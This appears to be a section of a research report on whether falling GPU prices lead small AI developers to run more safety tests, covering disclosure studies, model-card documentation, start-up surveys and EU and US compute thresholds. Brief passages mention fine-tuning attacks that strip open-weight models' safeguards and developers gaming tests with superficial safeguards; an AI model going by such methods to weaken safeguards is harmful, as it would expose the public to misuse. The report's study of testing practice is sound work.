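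H100 rental prices fell by more than half between late 2023 and October 2025 on SemiAnalysis's composite index. Over roughly the same period, the average release score fell from 0.55 in the second half of 2023 to 0.42 in the first nine months of 2025. Cheaper compute did not bring a general rise in reporting, though it may still have had a positive effect that something else outweighed.

The decline in reporting has several possible explanations. New developers that disclose less may have joined the sample, but this can't fully explain the decline because some established companies also reported less. Meta gave detailed results on bias for OPT and its first two Llama models, but only vague statements for its most recent release. Companies may also have become more secretive as competition grew, or more afraid of lawsuits. All of these things could have changed while prices were falling, and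 there is no comparison group because every developer faced the lower prices.

The data also mix developers of every size. A study of small developers would have to follow the same teams across several releases and count their tests as well as score the detail they report. Reuel and colleagues also finished collecting reports in October 2025, just before contract prices began to rise.

### Tests designed for open-weight models

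A developer can publish many results and still miss the main risks of releasing a model's parameters. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models, which stay under the developer's control. In a review for the research organisation RAND, they proposed four criteria for evaluating open-weight models in proportion to their particular risks, and checked 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

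Ordinary tests cover a model only as its developer released it, but users may later modify it. Stephen Casper and colleagues warn that relying on these tests could also encourage developers to game them with superficial safeguards, which look effective until somebody changes the model. Both papers point to the same omission, but they aren't independent assessments because Casper worked on both.

The RAND count combines all open-weight families, so it doesn't show whether small developers do worse than large ones. A shortage of compute is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Casper and colleagues found that well-funded developers also rarely report tests of modified models. Even at a hundred times the $960 estimated earlier for a 3-billion-parameter model, such tests would cost a frontier developer a small fraction of what it spent training its model.

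A lack of agreed methods is a more plausible obstacle. According to Casper and colleagues, there is no standard procedure for testing modified models. Two recent toolkits can run a range of modifications, but neither covers everything a user might do, and results can depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate. It is also unclear whether the attacker's effort is best measured in tokens, training steps, compute or something else. A small team that wanted to publish such a test would have to make all these choices itself, and readers would struggle to compare its result with anyone else's.

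Cheaper compute would help a team try more settings, but the team would still lack a standard for what to test. If a respected group published a short list of modifications that every open-weight developer should test, small teams could use it without doing the research first. Some might then start testing even if GPU prices stayed the same.

### Less well-known developers on Hugging Face

Unlike the developers discussed so far, most people who release models are not well known enough to appear in reviews. In June 2024, Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 repositories. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined the documentation of 456,545 that contained a ready-to-use model. Individuals had contributed 88% of these.

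| Documentation | Share of models | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation | 15.9% | 72,600 |
| Risks and limitations | 2.2% | 10,000 |
| Carbon emissions | 0.7% | 3,200 |
| All three | 0.1% | 500 |

The contrast with the largest developers is stark. The frontier system cards examined in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* cited about seven evaluations each.

Chakraborti and colleagues used software that checks whether someone has filled in a section of the model card, so the 2.2% figure does not show how many small developers test for safety. A section on risks might contain only a warning that the model can make mistakes, and a team might report a safety test under "Evaluation" and leave the risks section blank. The researchers did remove automatic filler such as "More information needed", which some training software inserts, and this gave a much lower figure for risk documentation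 than earlier research had reported.

Many of these models also have few users, and only about 5% were used in any application on Hugging Face. A student's homework exercise counts as much as a company's model with millions of downloads, so the figures describe the typical upload better than the typical model that people rely on.

Chakraborti and colleagues then looked for features that predict whether a model card documents risks. They used 7,092 models with public training data and known size, including a smaller group of 789 that had competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on six benchmarks. The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds of risk documentation, with the other features held constant. Except for company ownership and reporting an evaluation, each effect is for an increase of one standard deviation on the scale they used. An asterisk marks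 effects that were not statistically significant at their 1% threshold.

| Feature | 7,092 models | 789 leaderboard models |
|---|---|---|
| Card reports an evaluation | 2.5 | |
| Larger team | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| More parameters | 1.1* | 2.0 |
| More training data | 1.2 | 0.9* |
| Developer is a company | 0.8* | 0.2 |
| Higher leaderboard score | | 0.5 |

If a card without an evaluation has a 6% chance of documenting risks, multiplying the odds by 2.5 raises the chance to about 14%. So developers who report evaluations are much more likely to discuss risks, but most of them still don't. We also can't tell whether evaluating a model leads a developer to notice risks, because conscientious developers may fill in more sections of the card. Cards that reported carbon emissions were also much more likely to document risks, which fits that explanation.

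The leaderboard result suggests that competing on ability and paying attention to risk don't always go together. Models with higher scores were less likely to come with risk documentation, even after accounting for team size, model size and the number of entries. The direction is plausible, but the exact figure is not very reliable, because only about 69 of the 789 models had risk documentation and the researchers used those few cases to estimate the effects of 24 features at once.

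Neither group of models includes data on the developer's compute budget. Parameter count and training data size are rough substitutes, because bigger models and more data usually take more compute. Both are somewhat associated with risk documentation, but in each group only one of the two passed the threshold. Larger projects also tend to attract more scrutiny, which may partly explain the association. Team size predicted risk documentation more consistently, which fits the earlier argument that small developers often lack staff time more than GPU-hours.

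Writing about risks takes no GPU time. In an earlier Hugging Face study that Chakraborti and colleagues cite, people who used model cards found the risks section the longest and hardest to complete. Cheaper compute would make that section easier to write only if the team used it to run tests that produced definite results to report.

### What companies disclose when somebody asks

The documents released with a model may understate what the developer is willing to disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to effects after release. The researchers also asked companies for reports, which gave each company a chance to disclose information it had never published.

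Of the six companies that took part in all three editions, AI21 ranked first in 2025, up from fourth in 2023, yet it scored 0.29 in the study of release reports. The two results measure different things, and one depends on a single release, but they show that a small company can look secretive by one method and open by another. Asking small developers directly about their safety tests might reveal a good deal that model cards leave out.

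The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The average score fell by 17 points to 41, but the two years aren't directly comparable because Stanford CRFM made several indicators stricter. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, the largest drop mentioned. This could reflect less cooperation as well as less public disclosure, because Mistral prepared its own report in 2024, while the researchers had to gather the information themselves in 2025.

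The five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones. But releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee good documentation, since DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest. The score covers disclosure of many things besides safety tests, such as a model's size and design, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a company does a lot of safety work.

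### Three well-documented releases

The table covers three releases from 2025, chosen because their developers described both their compute and their tests in detail. They show what a team with limited resources can publish, but they are much better documented than most small developers' models.

| Release | Published compute | Ability tests | Tests for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 437,760 GPU-hours, excluding post-training | Knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents and others | None among the nine benchmarks that guided post-training |
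| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | About 1.4 million GPU-hours for the larger reasoning model | Mathematics, programming, knowledge and others | HarmBench, StrongREJECT, XSTest and others |
| *Deep Ignorance* models (EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute) | About 15,600 GPU-hours per model | Four general tests | Dangerous biology knowledge, before and after fine-tuning attacks |

The amount of compute doesn't predict the amount of safety work among these developers. By the earlier figures, the *Deep Ignorance* team had less money for compute than Hugging Face, but safety was the purpose of its project. Hugging Face wanted to make a capable small model and explain how it had done so. The price of compute also can't have kept Hugging Face from running the three benchmarks named for Olmo 3, since one pass would have cost less than a dollar, plus staff time.

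Olmo 3 also shows how published scores can change from one release to the next. Ai2 averaged 0.83 for sensitive content across the six releases that Reuel and colleagues examined. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, after they had finished collecting reports, but it would probably have raised the average, because a named benchmark with a concrete result normally earns at least 2 under their rules. Ai2 may have tested more because GPU rental prices had fallen by then, because it was developing more advanced models, or because it was doing much more post-training.

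A developer can also publish what other people need to do the testing. Latif and colleagues could trace how Olmo 3's unsafe answers changed during training because Ai2 had released the intermediate checkpoints. Hosting those files cost Ai2 far less than running every possible test itself would have. *Deep Ignorance* likewise reports how many documents its filter removed and how much computation the filtering took. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often lack both figures, which makes it hard to tell why filtering succeeds for one developer and fails for another.

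A small team could make its model card more useful, without extra compute, by listing the common types of safety test and marking each one as run, not run, or run but unpublished. Readers could then tell whether a missing result means that the test wasn't run or that its result wasn't published.

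## What leads small developers to do safety work or leave it out

Outsiders would have to guess why a small team skipped a safety test even if the team listed every test it hadn't run. The team may have run out of GPU-hours, have nobody who knows how to test for harm, or have no customer, investor or regulator who asks for results. Researchers have studied these causes mostly by asking people in the industry, whose answers reveal motives that don't appear in compute accounts or model cards. But people don't always know or admit why their company skipped a test, and few of those asked were training general-purpose models on a small budget.

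### Compute

Some of the clearest evidence that money can limit testing predates ChatGPT. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at start-ups, a city government, a venture capital firm and other organisations outside the largest technology companies. Models trained on the same data vary randomly, so large technology companies commonly train several copies and release the best one. Only one interviewee, a data engineer at a listed shopping company, described doing this. The director of engineering at a pet-care start-up said the company couldn't afford it.

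A start-up was training a model on videos of dogs. Each time it collected more videos, it retrained the model on all of them, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. The company therefore avoided adding more varied data until its users clearly needed it. Its product was still in testing, but Hopkins and Booth warn that the same caution after release can prolong a model's biases. Cheaper training would probably have helped, because the company could have trained several copies on the new data and kept one that still worked well.

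Training extra copies of a model counts as safety work only if the company compares them for harm. A shop that trains several copies and keeps the one with the most accurate recommendations has done capability runs. Resources also don't fully explain which companies trained extra copies. Hopkins and Booth place a publicly listed pet-diagnostics company in the same top resource band as the shopping company, which they single out as the most technology-first of the group. The diagnostics company instead tried two methods of explaining its model's predictions and worked with designers on showing users how uncertain those predictions were.

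Hopkins and Booth found their interviewees through cold emails and personal contacts, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common any practice is. Prices have also changed what a small team can afford. At the $8 to $24 per run estimated earlier, fine-tuning three extra copies of a small language model would cost at most $72, about as much as an hour of an engineer's time. The dog-video start-up's problem now seems more typical of teams that pretrain their own models.

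### Staff and expertise

Reuel and colleagues scored release reports and supplemented the scores with ten interviews in September 2025. Five interviewees worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. An evaluation developer at a non-profit named "the lack of research personnel" as a barrier. An evaluator at a company in France said that most of the topics had no meaningful tests and that designing new ones was "incredibly time consuming".

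A published test can solve the evaluator's problem, but it only partly solves the non-profit's, because somebody still has to run the test and interpret the results. The chat test priced earlier needed two days of an engineer's time because it already existed. If the engineer first had to spend four weeks designing it, that would add $12,000 at $75 an hour. Running the model and grading its answers for all 200 passes would still cost $90, of which $16 is GPU time, so halving GPU prices would save $8.

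None of the people Reuel and colleagues quote on barriers mentions the price of compute. The closest comment is a start-up employee's guess that non-profits evaluate less widely because they "have less resources", which could mean GPUs, staff or both. The guess also fits poorly with the scores, which averaged the same for non-profits and companies.

Hopkins and Booth found a similar gap between concern and ability. Eleven of their 17 interviewees worried about releasing a biased model, but their methods for finding bias were underdeveloped. Some didn't know how to collect varied data systematically, or which kinds of variety mattered. The pet-care start-up found it needed variety in the backgrounds of its videos as well as in the dogs. Some companies hire consultants for such problems, but Hopkins and Booth consider this unrealistic for organisations with little money.

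A team without this expertise may also underestimate how much testing it needs. Five interviewees said a person could catch or override their model's mistakes, but Hopkins and Booth cite earlier research that found people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone. The chief operating officer of a healthcare start-up with fewer than 15 employees described its model's blind spots as low risk because an error might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60, though that difference might matter to the patient.

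The interviews by Reuel and colleagues are weak evidence about small developers. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and say the sample doesn't represent smaller organisations. They describe only one interviewee as working at a start-up. The interview guide also called for showing people charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations, which may have influenced the answers.

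A shortage of staff can also result from the team's priorities. A company with money for one more employee can hire a tester or another engineer to train models. If it hires the engineer, nobody will have time for safety tests later because of the company's own choice. Chakraborti and colleagues found that larger teams document risks more often, but we don't know from this what the extra people were hired to do, so priorities could explain that finding too.

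### Customers

A model designer at an American company told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If small developers work the same way, cheaper compute would increase safety testing only where a customer or a law already gave them a reason to do it.

Customers seem to care about some harms much more than others. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic output because they worry about their reputation, which bias and unequal performance affect less. The model designer likewise said that some companies test heavily for sensitive content, while bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. This fits the release reports, in which developers covered sensitive content most consistently. But the start-up employee gave a different reason, that people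 know more about sensitive content and find it easier to measure. Either explanation would produce the same pattern, so the scores can't distinguish between them.

Customers can also push a small team to improve capability. Two language-learning start-ups told Hopkins and Booth that users expected translations at least as good as Google Translate's. Neither company could afford to match that quality or to pay for Google's service. To reduce the risk of failure, both narrowed what their product did, although this may have lost them users. With cheaper compute, they would have had a strong reason to spend the savings on better translations.

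Complaints and poor results sometimes lead to more testing. A shopping start-up trained its recommendation model to get more clicks, and when the model began to recommend blurry pictures and strange content, the team checked its behaviour more strictly. Pressure from customers works best for failures that they can see and that affect them. A shopper notices a blurry picture immediately, but an ordinary user of a chat model is unlikely to find out that the model would help someone else write malicious software. If the model is open-weight, the victim of misuse may have no connection to the developer.

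Selling to businesses doesn't determine how much a company reports, since Cohere and Mistral both do so but report different amounts. Better evidence on customers' influence would come from following developers before and after a large customer made safety results a condition of buying. For example, a public agency might start to require results from a named test. The evidence would be stronger if similar developers didn't sell to that agency, because they could serve as a comparison.

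### Investors and partners

The largest source on investors and partners is *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), a survey of AI start-ups from early 2021. The researchers received answers from 225 start-ups and analysed up to 160 in detail. Of those 160, 93 (58%) had adopted ethical principles for AI. The researchers then asked whether following the principles had harmed the firm in any way.

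| Because of its principles, the firm had | Firms | Share of the 93 firms with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 40% |
| Dropped training data | 33 | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 11% |

More than half of the firms with principles reported taking at least one of these three actions. The other firms' principles may not have affected their decisions, or those firms may never have received an offer they should have refused. None of the three actions is a safety evaluation. Dropping training data is the closest to the safety work discussed earlier, but a firm may have done it to protect privacy rather than to make its model less harmful.

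Partners seem to matter somewhat. Start-ups that shared data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, 15 points more likely to have dropped data and 23 points more likely to have turned down business. Bessen and colleagues adjusted for the start-ups' size and location, but they can't tell whether the large firms influenced their partners or preferred partners that were already careful. Their statistical models also explain only about 3% of the variation in which start-ups have principles.

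The evidence on investors is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract links principles to funding from institutional investors after the initial "seed" stage, but in the simplest comparison, start-ups with such funding were 24 percentage points less likely to have principles. The researchers found a positive effect only for the combination of later-stage funding and funding received before the end of 2019. Taken together, the separate estimates imply that firms with both were still about 16 points less likely to have principles than firms with neither. At most a few dozen firms had later-stage funding, so even this result is uncertain. The abstract of the version published that July, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), doesn't mention funding.

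*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) covers a larger sample of 376 start-ups, 59% of which had ethics principles. Having principles was not related to raising more money later, but dropping data, turning down business and hiring minority programmers each were. Investors may reward firms that act on their principles, or firms that are doing well may find it easier both to refuse customers and to attract investors.

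Investors can also make a team less careful. According to Hopkins and Booth, start-ups often use a model's accuracy to reassure investors, which may lead them to prioritize varied data less. More compute could help such a team improve its accuracy figure without making the model safer.

Only 6% of the start-ups that Bessen and colleagues contacted replied. If firms without principles were half as likely to reply as firms with them, the true share with principles would be about 41%, not the 58% found in the survey. The researchers adjusted for some differences between firms that did and didn't reply, but interest in ethics is hard to adjust for. The survey also predates ChatGPT and covers start-ups that use AI in many kinds of products. Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey since then asking small model developers about red-teaming or tests for harm.

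Partnerships could also confound a study of compute grants. Amazon, Google and Microsoft share data with some start-ups and also rent out computing power. Bessen and colleagues suggest that such firms may spread their norms through accelerators, marketing programmes and cloud services. If a cloud company gave a small developer free GPU-hours along with advice on responsible AI, and the developer then ran more safety tests, the advice could be the reason. To isolate the effect of compute, a study would have to give some teams GPU-hours without advice.

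### What the law requires

Laws aimed at the most capable AI models mostly exclude small developers, because coverage depends on the number of operations used to train a model and sometimes also on the developer's revenue.

| Law | Which models | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than about 10^23 operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
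| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | The above, plus evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports and security | In force |
| California | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; safety frameworks for developers with over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Same definition as California | Similar to California's | Starts in January 2027 |
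| Illinois | Similar definition | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 |

The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. It is a rule of thumb, and the model must also be able to generate language, images or video. The act itself sets the 10^25 figure for systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm. The US think tank Third Way notes that the EU can also put a model below 10^25 in the stricter category because of its capabilities.

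The EU simplified its AI Act in 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the revision delays some duties and simplifies others for smaller organisations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its June vote, says the law's main provisions and risk-based approach are unchanged. The EU Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Enforcement has so far focused on large companies. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

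Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes. The three state laws are deliberately narrow. California designed its thresholds to spare smaller companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. The law firm ZwillGen adds that all developers above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed model, while some other duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. New York's law originally covered distilled models too, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them. AI Law Tracker lists the law's start date as 1 January 2027.

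Illinois's law is the first to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for the audits. In California, audits remain voluntary, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the governor has asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent checks mandatory.

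A law that reaches small firms may change what they do. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, can apply to a start-up no matter how little compute it uses. Bessen and colleagues found that 63% of the start-ups they surveyed had created a position, moved resources or deleted data to comply with it. These firms were 24 percentage points more likely to have ethical principles, 18 points more likely to have dropped training data because of those principles and 14 points more likely to train staff about bias. But firms that were already more careful may also have taken GDPR more seriously. Hopkins and Booth, by contrast, describe the effects of privacy law on their interviewees as subdued.

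Legal duties could also take staff away from testing, since a team with one person available for safety could end up spending that person's time on paperwork. Reuel and colleagues warn that new reporting requirements could burden small developers disproportionately unless they get help complying. They suggest standard templates, public tools for reporting energy and compute use, and legal protection for developers that report problems in good faith.

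### SmolLM3 and the thresholds

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, SmolLM3's final run used

6 × 3 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

The table compares this with the legal thresholds. The costs assume $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation on H100s.

| Threshold | SmolLM3's final run compared with it | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23, EU general-purpose model | Twice as large | $225,000 |
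| 10^25, EU systemic risk | One-fiftieth | $22.5 million |
| 10^26, US state laws | One five-hundredth | $225 million |

SmolLM3 therefore counts as a general-purpose model under the EU guidelines but is far below the level at which the EU or any US state would require special safety measures. The EU duties began in August 2025, a month after SmolLM3's release, and the act gave developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

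The EU also exempts open-source models from some of these duties, unless they are models with systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. An exempt developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. SmolLM3 appears to qualify for the exemption.

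The EU lets open-source developers skip documentation that would include how they tested the model and what they found. Their two remaining duties, on copyright and training data, don't involve testing for harm. So Hugging Face could meet the rules for SmolLM3 without checking whether the model answers dangerous requests.

Teams that fine-tune other developers' models are even less likely to have these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For SmolLM3, that would be about 74,000 GPU-hours. A fine-tuning run of 12 GPU-hours is roughly 6,000 times too small, so no plausible fall in GPU prices would bring an ordinary fine-tuning team under these rules. Yet 12 GPU-hours of fine-tuning can be enough to damage a model's safeguards.

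### When cheaper compute moves a team over a threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as compute gets cheaper. Suppose a team has $150,000 for its final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, it can buy 75,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 6.7 × 10^22 operations, which is below the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. If the price halves and the team spends the same amount, it can do about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold. The team then has legal duties, even though its budget and staff haven't grown. It must write technical documentation if its model is closed, but needs only the copyright policy and the data summary if the model is open.

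Cheaper compute can make safety testing compulsory for a mid-sized company by pushing a training run over a regulatory threshold. A company that spends $15 million on a run, a little less than the estimated cost of MiniMax's Hailuo 02, gets 6.7 × 10^24 operations at $2 per GPU-hour and 1.3 × 10^25 at $1. At the lower price, the run is large enough that the EU would presume the model poses systemic risk. If the company offered the model in Europe, it would have to evaluate it and test it against attacks, even if it would rather spend the savings on something else.

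This is less likely to happen under the US state laws. A run at the threshold of 10^26 operations costs about as much as Z.ai's research compute for a year. Even if GPU prices fell far enough for a small company to afford such a run, the strictest duties would still apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Companies may also stay just below a threshold. Brookings, a US think tank, describes a worry that California's law encourages this by creating a "regulatory cliff" at its compute or revenue limit. A company that did this in Europe might train its model with 9 × 10^24 operations and use what it saved for experiments. It would then have a larger iteration budget but fewer legal reasons to use any of it for safety.

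Better training methods create the opposite problem, because a model can become more dangerous without crossing any threshold. An earlier California bill would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary, critics said this threshold could eventually catch routine work while missing smaller models trained more efficiently. Distillation is one way to train such models. The trade group CCIA also argues that small entities can build models about as capable and risky as those of large developers. Its members include large technology companies, which would benefit if the rules also covered their smaller competitors, but the argument is reasonable for models that are cheap to train and easy to misuse.

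Researchers could check whether the law causes more testing by comparing models just above and just below 10^25 operations. If it does, models above the line should come with noticeably more evaluations than similar models below it. The comparison would be unreliable if careful companies were more willing to cross the line, or if companies under-reported their compute to appear below it. There may also be too few models near the threshold to give a clear answer.

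### Developers of similar size

The law can't explain why the three well-documented releases described earlier differ in safety work. Each *Deep Ignorance* model used about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, too few to count as a general-purpose model under the EU guidelines. SmolLM3 used about 2 × 10^23, and the larger Olmo 3 model used roughly 10^24, judging by its GPU-hours. All three are far below the systemic-risk threshold, yet the *Deep Ignorance* team did the most safety work for its size, and the Allen Institute ran named safety tests on Olmo 3 that weren't among the benchmarks used to guide SmolLM3.

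Compute explains little of the difference in routine tests, because one pass through the three chat benchmarks costs less than a dollar. Staff shortages better explain why teams skip tests they would like to run, and the SmolLM3 team was clearly short of time. But the Allen Institute and Hugging Face haven't published how many hours they had for safety work, so their staffing can't be compared.

These differences are probably best explained by whether safety results are part of what a team set out to deliver. They were the purpose of the *Deep Ignorance* project. For other teams, a customer or partner can create a similar expectation, as the model designer's remark and the start-up survey both suggest. However, the mixed record of companies that sell to businesses is a reason not to treat customers as the main cause. Neither Cohere nor Mistral has published what its customers ask for, so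 the difference between them could come from customers' demands, the companies' own priorities or what each chooses to publish.

Explaining a team's safety work by its values is circular if researchers infer those values from how much safety work it did. They could avoid this by recording the team's goals before the work begins, using sources such as its funding agreement, job advertisements or customer contracts. They could then check whether those goals predict safety testing better than the team's GPU-hours or number of staff do.

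Even a team whose main goal is safety can run out of compute. Rathi and Radford did, so they settled for medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With cheaper compute, they could have studied dangerous knowledge directly. A team with no interest in that question could have used the same GPU-hours to train a bigger model.
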